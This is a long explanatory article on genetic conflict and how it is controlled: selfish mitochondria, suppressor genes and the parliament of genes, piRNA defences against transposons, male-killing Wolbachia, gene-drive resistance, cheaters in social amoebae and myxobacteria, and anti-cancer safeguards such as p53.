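Mitochondria and chloroplasts have their own DNA and multiply inside the cell, and meiosis does not share them out evenly. If both parents contributed them, two unrelated lineages would compete inside each offspring, and a lineage that multiplied faster could spread even if it harmed the cell.

Most species avoid this by inheriting each type from only one parent. Fair meiosis keeps rivals together and gives them equal chances, whereas one-parent inheritance excludes one parent's copies, so those that remain are close relatives with little to gain from competing. Ågren and colleagues modelled early cells that reproduced by fusing with others of the same size. In the model, selfish mitochondria evolved readily, and one-parent inheritance then evolved to control them.

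The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* still reproduces by fusing equal-sized cells. Its plus mating type passes on the chloroplasts and its minus type the mitochondria, and the cell eliminates the other set of each at different times and by different means. Ågren and colleagues suggest that the two systems evolved separately, each in response to its own conflict. This fits their model, but one species is weak evidence for an event more than a billion years ago, and they accept that other factors may have contributed.

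One-parent inheritance creates a new conflict, between the sexes. In species where only mothers pass on mitochondria, a mitochondrial mutation can spread if it helps females, even if it harms males. Male sterility in monkeyflower hybrids is an example. Mutations that harm only males can persist even without helping females, an effect known as Mother's Curse. Animal mitochondria seem to cause less trouble than those of plants, possibly because they have kept only a dozen or so genes. Bacteria that insects inherit from their mothers can do far more damage. *Wolbachia* kills male eggs in the great eggfly butterfly and can reduce males to a few percent of the population.

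## Suppressor genes and the parliament of genes

Some selfish genes get round fair meiosis, and mitochondria and *Wolbachia* bacteria never go through it. Suppressor genes provide another defence against them.

Leigh compared the genome to a parliament to explain why suppressors should usually prevail over harmful elements. A mutation that silences a harmful element can spread at almost any gene in the genome, whereas only a few genes benefit from the element spreading. Leigh called these few genes the "cabal" and the rest of the genome the "commonwealth".

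This argument largely leaves out the fitness lost by silencing a selfish element, the wait for a suitable mutation, and the evolution of the element itself. Scott and West (2019) model all three in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*.

### When a suppressor spreads

The models follow a "trait distorter", a gene that raises its own transmission by pushing some trait away from the value that is best for the individual. One example is a gene on the X chromosome that makes a male father mostly daughters. Let d be the size of the distortion. Individuals with one copy of the distorter pass it to a fraction (1 + t)/2 of their offspring, and all carriers lose a fraction h of their offspring. Both t and h increase with d. A rare distorter spreads if

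h < t(1 − h)

and, if nothing suppresses it, every member of the population eventually carries it.

Now suppose that a mutation on another chromosome silences the distorter. The suppressor is active only in carriers of the distorter, and it costs them a fraction s of their offspring. Once the distorter is universal, an individual without the suppressor leaves 1 − h offspring and an individual with it leaves 1 − s. The suppressor therefore spreads if

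s < h

For example, suppose suppression reduces carriers' output of offspring by 10%, and let t = d and h = d/2. A mild distorter with d = 0.1 enters 55% of the offspring of one-copy carriers and reduces its carriers' output by 5%. It escapes suppression because silencing it would lose twice as many offspring as tolerating it. A distorter with d = 0.6 enters 80% of the offspring and reduces output by 30%. A suppressor of this distorter spreads because it raises its carriers' output from 70% to 90% of normal. The threshold is d = 0.2, where the distorter also reduces output by 10%.

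A distorter that triggers suppression dies out, because the active suppressor lowers the fitness of the distorter's carriers and the distorter no longer gets extra transmission. If the suppressor is active in every individual, the distorter becomes neutral and can persist in the population undetected.

Scott and West expect suppressors to reduce their carriers' fitness only slightly in nature. One fruit-fly suppressor, for instance, destroys a sex-ratio distorter's RNA before the cell can make protein from it. Their expectation is a reasonable inference from the mechanism, but not a measurement of the effect on fitness.

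### Why distorters become more harmful

Selection usually favours stronger distorters, even though a mild one could avoid suppression. A stronger version replaces a weaker one if its extra transmission outweighs the extra harm to its carriers. In the example above, a mutant that raises d from 0.15 to 0.25 gains 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.0875 in transmission and loses 0.05 through harm, so it spreads. It also raises the harm from 7.5% to 12.5%, which is enough to favour the suppressor. Without suppression, d would continue to rise until carriers lost half their offspring.

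Mild distorters last only if the harm from further distortion outweighs the gain in transmission earlier, because the gain is small or the harm is much greater. Scott and West found the same pattern in models of an X-chromosome driver, a gene for helping relatives that is active only when it comes from the mother, and a bacterial gene that moves between cells.

Studies of fruit flies provide some support. Populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger sex-ratio distorters also have stronger suppression, and experimental populations of two species evolved suppression when an X-chromosome driver was present.

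### Who votes in the parliament

So far the calculation assumes that a suppressor arises promptly. To model the wait, let m be the share of the genome that gains from a distortion. New distorters arise in this minority and suppressors in the remaining 1 − m. If both kinds of mutation are equally common per gene, and each spreads quickly once it appears, the average distortion over time is

d × m/(1 − m)

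In women, the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus could gain from a surplus of daughters, and together they make up about 4% of the genome. With d = 0.6, the average distortion is 0.6 × 0.04/0.96 = 0.025. For the Y chromosome of *Drosophila melanogaster*, which has about 0.1% of the genes, it is 0.0006. If the minority grew to half the genome, the average would be 0.6. Genome size does not affect the average, because a larger genome produces distorters and suppressors faster by the same factor.

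A single suppressor can be enough to stop a cheating gene, so the parliament of genes does not need a majority vote. A larger majority still helps because it has more places in the genome where a suppressor can arise. Which genes form the majority depends on the conflict. The X chromosome is in the minority when the conflict is over a surplus of daughters, but it is part of the majority against Segregation Distorter, the sperm-killing element on the fly's second chromosome.

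*Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* reports a test of 88 strains from North Carolina whose chromosomes had a target vulnerable to the driver. Without suppression, the driver used in the test passes to all of a male's offspring, but in 74 of the strains it passed to fewer than 90%. The researchers found suppressors on the X, second and third chromosomes, but none on the Y. One suppressor on the X roughly doubled the offspring of males with the driver, from 104 to 225, so the majority's interest in suppression, which Leigh described, can be large.

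Scott and West's equations do not cover Segregation Distorter, however, because it gains by killing rival sperm and does not need to change any trait of the body. They exclude transposons for the same reason.

### How small RNAs silence a new transposon

Animals control transposons largely with piRNAs, RNA molecules about 22 to 32 letters long. Each piRNA guides a protein to RNA with a matching (complementary) sequence. The protein may cut that RNA or help shut down the DNA that produces it.

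To silence a new transposon, a fly needs piRNAs that match it. The usual explanation for how it acquires them is the trap model. Certain regions of the genome, called piRNA clusters, contain the remains of old transposons, and cells turn RNA copies of these regions into piRNAs. If a new transposon jumps into a cluster, the cell starts making piRNAs against all its other copies. In the cells that produce eggs, cutting the transposon's RNA generates more piRNAs, which amplifies the response.

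Clusters make up about 3.5% of the *D. melanogaster* genome. If a transposon landed at random, it would have about an even chance of hitting a cluster at least once in 20 jumps.

Rafanel, Protsenko and colleagues (2026), in *Retrovirus insertions in host transcripts trigger de novo piRNA immunity*, studied how flies acquired a genetic memory of Tirant, a transposon that reached *D. melanogaster* in the mid-20th century. They crossed 13 strains that carried Tirant with flies in which a marker gene showed whether Tirant's control sequence was active. Eight strains silenced the marker completely and five partly. In ten strains the silencing came entirely from the X chromosome. Eight of these had a copy of Tirant inserted backwards in a large cluster called *flamenco*, and the other two probably did too. Most of these insertions arose independently.

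In the other three strains, some or all of the silencing came from copies of Tirant inserted backwards near the ends of ordinary genes. When Rafanel and colleagues put one of these genes into unprotected flies, it silenced Tirant completely. The silencing disappeared when they made the cell stop transcribing the gene before the insertion. Two other strains each had a copy of Tirant at the same place in another gene, but the copies faced opposite ways, and only the backwards one produced piRNAs.

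Flies therefore don't need to recognize a transposon as foreign to silence it. If a copy lands backwards in DNA that the cell already transcribes, the resulting RNA is complementary to the transposon's own RNA, which can be enough to trigger silencing. The trap model is too narrow, but it is correct that a transposon creates the memory that silences it by jumping.

### The race against the P element

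The P element is a transposon that American flies came to silence in less than 40 years. It spread through all wild populations of *D. melanogaster* between about 1950 and 1970, according to *Telomeric Trans-Silencing in Drosophila melanogaster*. Laboratory strains collected earlier have no defence against it, and when their females mate with wild males that carry the P element, the offspring are often sterile. *piRNA-Guided Transposon Silencing and Response to Stress in Drosophila Germline* explains that the reverse cross is fertile because wild females pass piRNAs against the P element to their eggs.

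Suppression can arise even faster in the laboratory. Beaumont, Selvaraju and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions*, introduced the P element into three populations of 250 flies and followed them for 100 generations. In two populations, piRNAs against the element appeared between generations 25 and 40, and it levelled off at 20 to 26 copies per genome.

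In the third population, numbers levelled off at about 7 copies without a piRNA defence, although at least one copy had landed in a cluster. Only about 2% of the copies were still intact, compared with 50% or more in the other two populations. Most of the rest were shortened copies that cannot make the enzyme needed to jump but can use the enzyme made by intact copies. Some probably also make a defective protein that blocks it. These shortened copies, which cheat on the intact ones, seem to have stopped the P element's spread without help from the rest of the genome.

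Defences do not always arise in time. Beaumont and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one population failed to develop an effective defence and its flies' fitness fell sharply, and another in which a population died out.

### Male-sterile plants and male-killing bacteria

Conflicts over sex show most clearly why the majority's interest differs from the minority's. Suppose a plant bears 100 seeds and its pollen fathers 100 more on other plants. A gene in the plant's nucleus enters half of each group, or 100 seeds. Its mitochondria enter all 100 seeds it bears but none of those its pollen fathers. If a mitochondrial gene stops the plant making pollen, and the saved resources produce 10 more seeds, the mitochondria's total rises from 100 seeds to 110, while the nuclear gene's falls from 100 to 55.

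Selection therefore strongly favours restorers, nuclear genes that restore pollen production. In the monkeyflower, restorers suppress male sterility except in hybrids, but this does not show how long the restorers took to evolve.

Biologists have watched a suppressor spread in the great eggfly butterfly, *Hypolimnas bolina*. Its male-killing *Wolbachia* pass only from mothers to offspring, so killing sons doesn't reduce their transmission. In Samoa in 2001, 99% of females carried the bacteria and there was one male for every 100 females (Hornett, Kageyama and Hurst, 2022, *Sex determination systems as the interface between male-killing bacteria and their hosts*). Every butterfly has one father and one mother, so the average male had 100 times as many offspring as the average female. A gene that let sons survive therefore had an enormous advantage, and by 2006, fewer than 10 generations after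 males began to increase, the sexes were almost equally common.

Yet Samoa's shortage of males had lasted for more than a century. In *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina*, Reynolds, Hornett and colleagues (2019) put the delay before suppression at 800 to 1,000 generations across several populations. Hornett and colleagues, who assume fewer generations a year, estimate about 400 for Samoa. The suppressor probably reached Samoa with an immigrant butterfly. In Tahiti, male-killing has continued without suppression since at least 1930.

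If a suppressor greatly reduces its carriers' fitness, that could explain a delay in its spread while the bacteria are rare. Males that survive infection cannot produce viable offspring with uninfected females, so saving them brings little benefit when most females are uninfected. But once more than 90% of females carry the bacteria, models predict that even a suppressor with such severe effects will spread. Reynolds and colleagues also ruled out a need for mutations in several parts of the genome, because they found only one region necessary for suppression, on chromosome 25. They conclude that the right mutation, or set of mutations within that region, must be very rare.

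The region may contain *doublesex*, a gene central to sex determination in insects. If suppression depends on changing such an important gene, few mutations may work. In that case, suppression would not evolve much sooner just because thousands of other genes would benefit from it.

### Resistance to engineered gene drives

*Doublesex* is also the target of a gene drive designed to wipe out malaria mosquitoes. The drive cuts the gene on the matching chromosome, and the cell usually repairs the break by copying the drive into it. Nearly all offspring then inherit the drive, and females with two copies are sterile. Engineers chose *doublesex* because most mutations that would stop the drive from cutting the gene also stop the gene from working. In laboratory cages, the drive eliminated populations without any sign of resistance.

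In *Engineering resilient gene drives for sustainable malaria control*, Morianou, Phillimore and colleagues (2026) searched for resistance to a gene drive by generating about 4,000 mutations at its target. They found one that blocked the drive completely and left females fertile. When they added it to caged populations at a frequency of 9%, it rose to 74–87% of the chromosomes without the drive within eight generations. The drive then declined. A second mutation gave partial resistance. The drive still spread, but the population survived, with reproduction about 40% lower.

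In simulations, the chance that resistance evolves to a drive that cuts one site exceeds 5% in populations of more than about 600 mosquitoes, so resistance is almost certain in the wild. A drive that cuts two sites should keep the chance below 5% in populations of up to 36 million, and one that cuts three sites in populations of up to 520 billion. Wild populations may number 200 million. These figures assume that mosquitoes mate at random across the whole population, that none is resistant at the start and that resistance is equally rare at every site.

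This kind of resistance comes from a mutation in the target that protects its own chromosome, so it does not depend on a parliament of genes. But Ågren and colleagues note that suppressors elsewhere in the genome also arise easily. They argue that a drive is most likely to last if suppressing mutations are hard to produce or if the drive does less harm than suppression would. The second condition is the same threshold that protects mild distorters in Scott and West's model.

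### What suppression leaves in the genome

Transposons make up only 3% of the genome in yeast but about half in humans and 78% in Antarctic krill. The parliament of genes has failed badly at keeping selfish DNA out of the genome in many species, but it has done much better at keeping bodies working. Silencing stops a transposon from jumping but does not remove the copies it has already made, and these gradually accumulate mutations until they can no longer move. Much of the transposon DNA in a genome can therefore be left over from invasions that ended long ago.

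The threshold for suppression may be another reason why so much of this DNA remains. Selection is weak against a copy that does almost no harm, and suppressing it may reduce the organism's fitness more than leaving it alone would. This is only a plausible explanation, because it extends Scott and West's reasoning to elements that their models don't include.

Biologists can also overestimate how completely a selfish element has been suppressed. They long regarded *Stellate*, a sex-ratio driver in *D. melanogaster*, as a mostly silenced relic, but *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* describes new genetic evidence that it is probably still active in wild populations. Suppression may also be temporary, because drivers can evolve ways around their suppressors.

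Control can also break down after it has evolved. The alpine plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control of one class of transposons, and its genome now contains more transposon-derived DNA than the entire genomes of related species.

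## Cheater control in social amoebae and myxobacteria

Most animals and plants grow each body from a single cell, which limits cheating between cells without requiring suppressor genes. Apart from new mutations, the body's cells are clones, so their relatedness is 1 however mixed the previous generation was.

When each body grows from a single cell, cheaters also can exploit only other cheaters. Suppose that 1% of the cells in a population are cheaters, and that a cheater is twice as likely as a cooperator to become a spore. About 2% of the spores are then cheaters. If each spore founds a body alone, about 2% of the new bodies consist entirely of cheaters, and if those bodies cannot make spores, the cheaters die out. If the spores instead mix and build bodies together, about 2% of the cells in every new body are cheaters. That share rises to about 4% in the next round and passes half by the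 seventh round, counting the first.

According to *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2011), the one exception is a new cheater mutation in a body of cooperators. It can have an advantage for a single generation, until its descendants have to found their own bodies. Starting a body from a single cell therefore does not stop cheaters that arise during the body's lifetime, such as cancer cells.

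In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) tested the effect of relatedness with two variants of the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, only one of which could fuse with other individuals. Cooperation stayed high in the variant that could not fuse but declined in every line of the variant that could, where spore yield fell to a third on average. The mutants that spread in these lines did less for the shared body but competed better after fusing with cooperators.

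Some multicellular bodies form when separate cells gather. Jahan, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity*, report that this kind of multicellularity has evolved independently in bacteria, archaea and several groups of eukaryotes. Unrelated cells can join these bodies, and cheaters can persist in them from one generation to the next. Ågren and colleagues note that organisms that are always multicellular have evolved only where groups grow clonally. The two best-studied species that gather this way, the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* and the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, both live in soil and build bodies only when they starve.

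### Stalk cells and spores

*D. discoideum* amoebae spend most of their lives alone, eating bacteria. When food runs out, they release cyclic AMP and crawl towards higher concentrations of it until tens to hundreds of thousands of cells have gathered. They form a slug, which can cross gaps in the soil that a single amoeba cannot. The slug then turns into a fruiting body. About a fifth of the cells, mostly from the front, form a stalk up to 4 mm high and die, leaving stiff cellulose walls. The rest become spores at the top, where a pillbug or worm is more likely to carry them away.

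Stalk cells seem to help their relatives, rather than simply being the losers of a contest to become spores. Cells short of sugar or weakened by acid are more likely to end up in the stalk, but weakness does not explain why they then build an elaborate structure for the spores. Medina, Shreenidhi and colleagues describe a genetic test in *Cooperation and conflict in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum*. If stalk cells did not help relatives, selection would remove harmful mutations from the genes active in them much less effectively, because only one cell in five becomes stalk. Those genes should then be at least four times as variable as the genes active in future spores. If stalk cells do help relatives, the expected ratio is only 1.03 to 1.17, and the observed variation fits this much better.

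Chance also affects which cells die. Cells that have just divided when food runs out are smaller and tend to become stalk. Strassmann and Queller (2011), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Control of Cheating in a Social Microbe*, compare this to the veil of ignorance, because a strain with cells at every stage of division cannot put them all into the spores. The outcome is only partly random, since better-fed cells are more likely to become spores.

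If two strains enter a fruiting body in equal numbers, each should supply half the spores, and a strain that supplies more is cheating. Some strains do this by making less stalk than others, which they also do when alone. Facultative cheaters change how many of their own or their partner's cells become spores in a mixture. For example, a strain that normally turns 80% of its cells into spores might raise this to 90%, or force its partner down to 70%. Obligate cheaters cannot develop properly without a partner to exploit. Cheating of some kind is common when wild strains are mixed in the laboratory. *Altruism and social cheating in the social amoeba* (2000) reports a clear cheater and victim in half of the mixtures tested.

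### Finding cheater genes

*Dictyostelium amoebae lacking an F-box protein form spores rather than stalk* (2000) describes an obligate cheater, a mutant that exploits normal cells but produces few or no spores alone. Researchers began with a large pool of amoebae, each with one gene disrupted at random, and let them build fruiting bodies together. They used the spores to start the next round and repeated this for 20 rounds, so any mutant that got into the spores more often became more common. One of the successful mutants had lost a gene called *fbxA*. When mixed with normal cells, it made spores instead of stalk and caused normal cells that had started to become spores to collect in the stalk region.

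Many different mutations can cause cheating. A larger screen, published in 2008, searched for cheaters that can still cooperate. The researchers kept only mutants that could build normal fruiting bodies alone, and put pools of them through several rounds of spore production. Medina and colleagues report that this identified 167 candidate genes. The researchers confirmed and further studied 31 of these, and mutations in 45% of the 31 had no significant effect on spore production when the mutant was alone. A mutant lacking another gene, *chtB*, supplies almost 60% of the spores when mixed equally with a normal strain, and its discoverers found no defects in its spore production, germination or general form.

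### How relatedness stops destructive cheaters

For *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007) collected wild fruiting bodies, mostly from deer dung around a field station in Virginia. They tested DNA from 88 whole fruiting bodies and found a single strain in 68 of them (77%), giving an average relatedness of at least 0.86. They also grew 1,039 individual spores from another 75 fruiting bodies. With this more direct method, they found a single strain in 69 of the 75 (92%) and a relatedness of 0.975.

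Researchers mixed the *fbxA* mutant with normal cells in different proportions to find out what relatedness is needed to stop it. The mutant took more than its share of the spores in every mixture, so it would keep spreading if groups formed at random. But groups with more mutants made fewer spores. Once mutants made up more than about a quarter of a group, a rare mutant in that group did worse than normal cells in groups without mutants. When a mutant is rare in the whole population, its share of its own group equals its relatedness to that group, so it cannot invade if relatedness is above about 0.25.

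Gilbert and colleagues also calculated whether other cheaters could spread in the wild. Suppose that a rare cheater never becomes stalk in a mixed fruiting body. It spends a fraction c of its time in bodies made only of its own strain, where it loses a fraction k of the normal spore output. If a quarter of the cells in a normal body become stalk, a cooperator has a 0.75 chance of becoming a spore. The cheater's average success is 0.75c(1 − k) + (1 − c), which is more than 0.75 only if

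k < (1 − c)/3c

If 77% of fruiting bodies contain a single strain, a cheater can spread only if it loses at most 10% of its spore output when alone. If 92% do, the limit is 3%. A cheater that makes no spores alone, like the *fbxA* mutant, could spread only if fewer than a quarter of fruiting bodies contained a single strain.

They then looked for destructive cheaters by growing 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies, and every one developed normally. This is good evidence that obligate cheaters are uncommon in that population, but it does not rule them out, because a sample of 95 would miss a cheater present in 1% of fruiting bodies more than a third of the time.

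Cheating evolved, as expected, when an experiment published in 2011 removed the protection of high relatedness. Researchers grew 24 lines of *D. discoideum* for 31 rounds of fruiting, or about 290 cell divisions. They started each round with a million spores gathered from across the plate, so new mutants kept meeting cooperators. By the end, strains from these lines cheated their ancestor, and many could no longer fruit alone.

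The effect of high relatedness on cheaters also depends on how it arises. In *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?*, Inglis, Ryu and colleagues (2017) found that cheaters increased most in a treatment designed to produce intermediate relatedness. The researchers had expected cheaters to do best at low relatedness. Structured growth, in which cells spread outward and stay near their relatives, raised relatedness but also favored cheaters that multiplied faster.

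In the wild, high relatedness probably comes mainly from relatives growing close together. Spores that land a couple of millimetres apart grow into separate patches, and starving cells gather with their neighbours. Even when strains start mixed, only the cells at the edge of a growing colony have room to divide, so their descendants form sectors of a single strain. These sectors form on laboratory agar, but nobody knows whether they form in soil. Relatedness in 0.2-gram soil samples is only about 0.52, well below that in fruiting bodies, so patches may not fully explain the high relatedness.

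### Recognising matching cells

Amoebae can also sort themselves by strain. In the related species *Dictyostelium purpureum*, different strains gather and then separate into mostly pure slugs. Sorting in *D. discoideum* is weaker and varies between experiments. Medina and colleagues describe an experiment that mixed wild strains in equal numbers and found a small but significant rise in relatedness, though not enough to explain the levels in nature.

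The sorting depends on two neighbouring genes, *tgrB1* and *tgrC1*, which vary more between strains than any others in the genome. They encode cell-surface proteins. TgrC1 on one cell binds to TgrB1 on another, and cells with poorly matched versions stick together less well. *Self-recognition in social amoebae is mediated by allelic pairs of tiger genes* (2011) showed that matching pairs of these genes directly help cells distinguish kin. Extra versions of the genes make no difference as long as two cells have one compatible pair.

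Jahan and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which cells with incompatible versions of the recognition genes kept an obligate cheater out of the final fruiting body. This protection may hold even though separated slugs sometimes fuse later. *Temporal regulation of kin recognition maintains recognition-cue diversity and suppresses cheating* reports that recognition is active while the cells gather and shuts down later in development. All the cheaters in the study also stopped cheating late in development. If most cheating happens early, strains that separate early can avoid it and still gain from fusing later into a larger body, which may disperse its spores better.

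The same proteins may control helping as well as sorting. Biologists call a gene a greenbeard if it gives its carriers a recognisable feature and makes them help others that have it. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* reports that cells with an activated *tgrB1* collected in the stalk region, and that the normal cells mixed with them made more spores. Cells with an inactivated *tgrB1* cheated their own kin. However, the cells with an activated *tgrB1* did not make significantly fewer spores, so the experiment showed more clearly that they helped other cells than that they gave up their own reproduction.

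### Cheating at a personal cost

Some mutations that should produce cheaters fail to do so because the mutated gene has a second function. Cells normally need the gene *dimA* to become stalk in response to a small molecule called DIF-1. Cells without *dimA* do not respond to it and move to the part of the slug where spores form. Late in development, however, most of them become stalk anyway, for reasons still unknown. They end up with fewer spores than normal cells in the same mixture, so selection acts against the mutation at any level of relatedness.

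The gene *csaA* helps cells stick together. On agar, mutants without it cheat, probably by slipping from the front of the slug to the back, where cells become spores. In soil, they stick together so poorly that they don't get into the group at all, so researchers who tested them only on agar would have classed them as successful cheaters.

Linking cooperation to an essential function in this way is a form of self-enforcement. Critics have argued that it cannot last, because a later mutation will separate the two functions. A *csaA* mutant could escape its handicap if it made the adhesion protein while cells were gathering and stopped once they had formed a slug. Jahan and colleagues accept this for many genes but point to ageing as a counterexample. Biologists think ageing results partly from genes that help the young and harm the old, and mutations have not separated those effects. Even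 a temporary link could help if cooperation is beneficial only when it is common, by protecting cooperators until they are numerous enough to persist without it.

Cheaters can also harm the group they exploit. A 2024 paper on the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* reports that shortened stalks may limit the success of obligate cheaters, because mixed fruiting bodies with shorter stalks are worse at dispersing spores. If so, laboratory spore counts would overstate how well cheaters do.

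### Evolving resistance

Cooperators that cannot avoid cheaters can evolve defences against them. In an experiment published in 2009, researchers mixed a pool of randomly mutated *D. discoideum* with *chtC*, a facultative cheater, and prevented the cheater from evolving. After four rounds of fruiting, they isolated a mutant that *chtC* could not cheat. They called it a "noble resister" because it cheated neither *chtC* nor its own ancestor. In another experiment, a strain that was usually a victim evolved resistance within 10 rounds.

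Resistance evolves more easily when the cheater is kept from evolving, but it can also appear when both sides can evolve. Medina and colleagues describe a 2015 test that paired obligate cheaters with other strains from the same evolving populations. The other strains had become resistant before the cheaters could take over, without becoming cheaters themselves. Resistance also avoids the free-rider problem in models of policing, because it directly protects the cell that has it.

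### Collapse and recovery in Myxococcus

Starving *M. xanthus* cells gather in their tens of thousands, but only a small minority become spores and most of the others die. In an experiment that Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer published in 2003, obligate cheaters, which need cooperators' help to make spores, became so common that they drove whole populations extinct. Selection favoured the cheaters within each mixed population until too few cooperators remained to help them.

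In 2006, Velicer's group reported that a population had recovered after a cheater spread through it until it crashed and produced extremely few spores. During the fourth round of starvation, a new mutation in one of the cheaters restored its ability to make spores when common. The resulting strain, named "phoenix", beat both the cheater and the original cooperator at every frequency tested, and apparently replaced them. Recovery required the right mutation to appear before the last spores were gone, so this is hardly a dependable defence, but it shows that an obligate cheater can evolve back into a cooperator.

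In an experiment published in 2011, Manhes and Velicer grew cooperators with a cheater lacking the signalling gene *csgA*. They replaced the cheater with the original version every round, so that only the cooperators could evolve. After 20 rounds, the cooperators had higher fitness than the cheaters in mixed groups. They also increased their ancestor's spore production, but only when the cheater was in the mixture too. Because a third party benefited, this result is closer to policing than the amoebae's resistance is. *The Limits of Our Explanation* notes that the mechanism is unknown, though researchers suspect the evolved strains release a substance that inhibits the cheaters.

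Resistance does not always evolve in response to cheaters. *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* found that *M. xanthus* strains that had evolved apart from a *csgA* cheater's parent strain could resist the cheater. In another experiment, separate laboratory populations became incompatible with each other although they had never met a foreign strain. An apparent defence may therefore be a side effect of signals and other social traits changing in isolation.

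Many *M. xanthus* strains kill unrelated cells on contact. *Aggregative chimeric multicellularity in the absence of lethal kin discrimination* (Weltzer, Roy and colleagues, 2026) found that two distantly related strains grown together could build mixed fruiting bodies when this killing was absent. Killing could therefore be part of the reason natural fruiting bodies contain only clonemates or close relatives.

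Small founding populations protect some kinds of cooperation more than others. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reduced *M. xanthus* populations to either a small or a larger number of cells, while selecting for growth, predation, fruiting body formation and germination. Under the more severe reductions, selection favoured only growth and fruiting, although the bacteria cooperate in all four.

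### Do laboratory cheaters matter in nature?

A strain that makes more than its share of spores is not necessarily fitter. In one study of *D. discoideum*, strains that made more spores also made smaller ones, which were less likely to survive, though a later study found no such relationship. Some amoebae, called loners, stay behind when the others gather and can start feeding at once if food returns. A strain that seems to be a victim of cheating may just leave more loners. Nobody knows how common loners are in soil or how well they survive there.

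Cheating may not determine which strains prosper, even in the laboratory. *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* tracked eight wild strains in 12 high-relatedness and 12 low-relatedness populations. Relatedness affected how well the surviving strains did, but their ability to cheat did not explain this effect.

The amoebae's genes provide the best evidence that cheating has mattered in the wild. A comparison of 160 genes from the 2008 screen suggested that selection had maintained both cheating and cooperative versions of these genes. Another study identified 79 genes whose activity changes when strains mix, and found that they had evolved unusually fast, as they would in an arms race between cheaters and resisters. Medina and colleagues consider this strong evidence, but the two sets of genes show different patterns, and Jahan and colleagues cite a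 further study that did not find rapid evolution.

The evidence on obligate cheaters in wild *M. xanthus* is less clear than in the amoeba. Jahan and colleagues write that nobody has isolated one from nature in either species. Yet *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution* reports that natural fruiting bodies include strains with severe developmental defects, which can make spores with help from their groupmates. Such a strain is a cheater only if it also gains an advantage over its helpers. Relatedness in these fruiting bodies is still very high. Among 120 sequenced isolates from six fruiting bodies, those from the same body differed by only a few recent mutations.

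High relatedness does much less to control cheaters that cooperate normally when alone. Gilbert and colleagues calculated that such a cheater can spread whenever some fruiting bodies are mixed. If 92% are pure, a strain that completely avoids the stalk in the mixed ones gains almost 3% per round of fruiting. Biologists do not know why mutants like *chtB* have not taken over. These mutants may have a weakness that appears only in soil, as the *csaA* mutant does.

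## Self-destruction of damaged cells

Cancer cells are cheaters that arise by mutation during a body's lifetime. Mutant cells that divide faster or die less often leave more descendants, so cancer develops by natural selection among the body's cells.

One mutation is rarely enough to make a cell malignant. In 2000, the cancer biologists Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg listed six abilities that cells acquire as they become malignant (*The Cheating Cell*, 2020). The cells divide without outside signals, ignore signals to stop, resist death, divide without limit, attract blood vessels and invade other tissues. Selection favours each change because it immediately helps the cell leave more descendants, even though the tumour will usually die with the body.

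### Multiplying small probabilities

Suppose a tissue contains 10 billion dividing cells, and each of a cell's safeguards against cancer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing by old age. If one failure were enough to cause cancer, a million cells would become cancerous. If cancer required two independent failures, 100 cells would. With three, the expected number would fall to 0.01, so about one person in 100 would get this cancer. With four, about one person in a million would.

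The failures are not independent if the first one helps the cell multiply. If each cell with the first failure grows into a clone of 1,000, a billion cells have that failure instead of a million. The expected number of cells with all three failures then rises from 0.01 to 10. Safeguards therefore work much better if they stop a mutant cell before it multiplies.

### What happens to a damaged cell

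The protein p53 coordinates much of a cell's response to damage. Healthy cells make it constantly but contain little of it, because another protein, MDM2, marks it for destruction. When DNA breaks, the enzyme ATM becomes active and, with a second enzyme, CHK2, attaches phosphate groups to p53. *Senescence* explains that this keeps p53 from being destroyed, so it builds up in the nucleus and switches on other genes.

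One of these genes makes p21, a protein that halts division to give the cell time for repairs. Another makes MDM2, which lowers the level of p53, so that p53 can rise and fall in pulses. According to *Dynamics of p53*, brief pulses soon after the damage lead to a pause in division and repair, while a sustained rise later leads to apoptosis. If the repair succeeds, the damage signal fades and the cell can divide again.

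In apoptosis, p53 increases the production of proteins such as Bax, which makes holes in the mitochondria. The molecules that leak out activate enzymes that cut up the cell from within, and other cells eat the remains. p21 protects damaged cells from apoptosis, but *Coordination of miR-192 and miR-22 in p53-Mediated Cell Fate Decision* notes that severe damage lowers p21 levels by reducing its production and speeding its breakdown.

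Senescence is a permanent halt to division in a cell that stays alive. *Developmental Acquisition of p53 Functions* associates it with oxidative stress, shortened chromosome ends, active oncogenes (genes that drive division in tumours) and damage that the cell could not repair during a pause in division. The severity of the damage also affects whether a cell becomes senescent or dies. Connective-tissue cells from mouse embryos become senescent after mild damage, but artificially high levels of p53 kill them. A high dose of a DNA-damaging drug can kill them even without p53. Biologists do not fully understand what determines the outcome.

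### Why the system is hard to disarm

Mutations that make a cell divide faster often also make it more likely to stop or die. For example, many tumours have an always-active mutant form of Ras, a protein that passes on growth signals. When researchers put this form into normal mouse cells, the cells divided more at first but then became senescent, provided they had working p53 (Tyner, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2002, *p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes*). This happens partly because excessive growth signals make cells produce Arf, a protein that stops MDM2 from removing p53. A cell with mutant Ras therefore usually needs a second mutation to benefit from the first. Ågren and colleagues report that plants also link cell division to cell death, so this defence may have evolved more than once.

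Cells also have two copies of most tumour suppressor genes, which restrain division, and one working copy is often enough. If the chance of losing one copy is 1 in 10,000, the chance of losing both through separate mutations is 1 in 100 million. The second loss can be more likely than the first, because a single error can delete a large piece of chromosome or replace the healthy copy with a duplicate of the damaged one.

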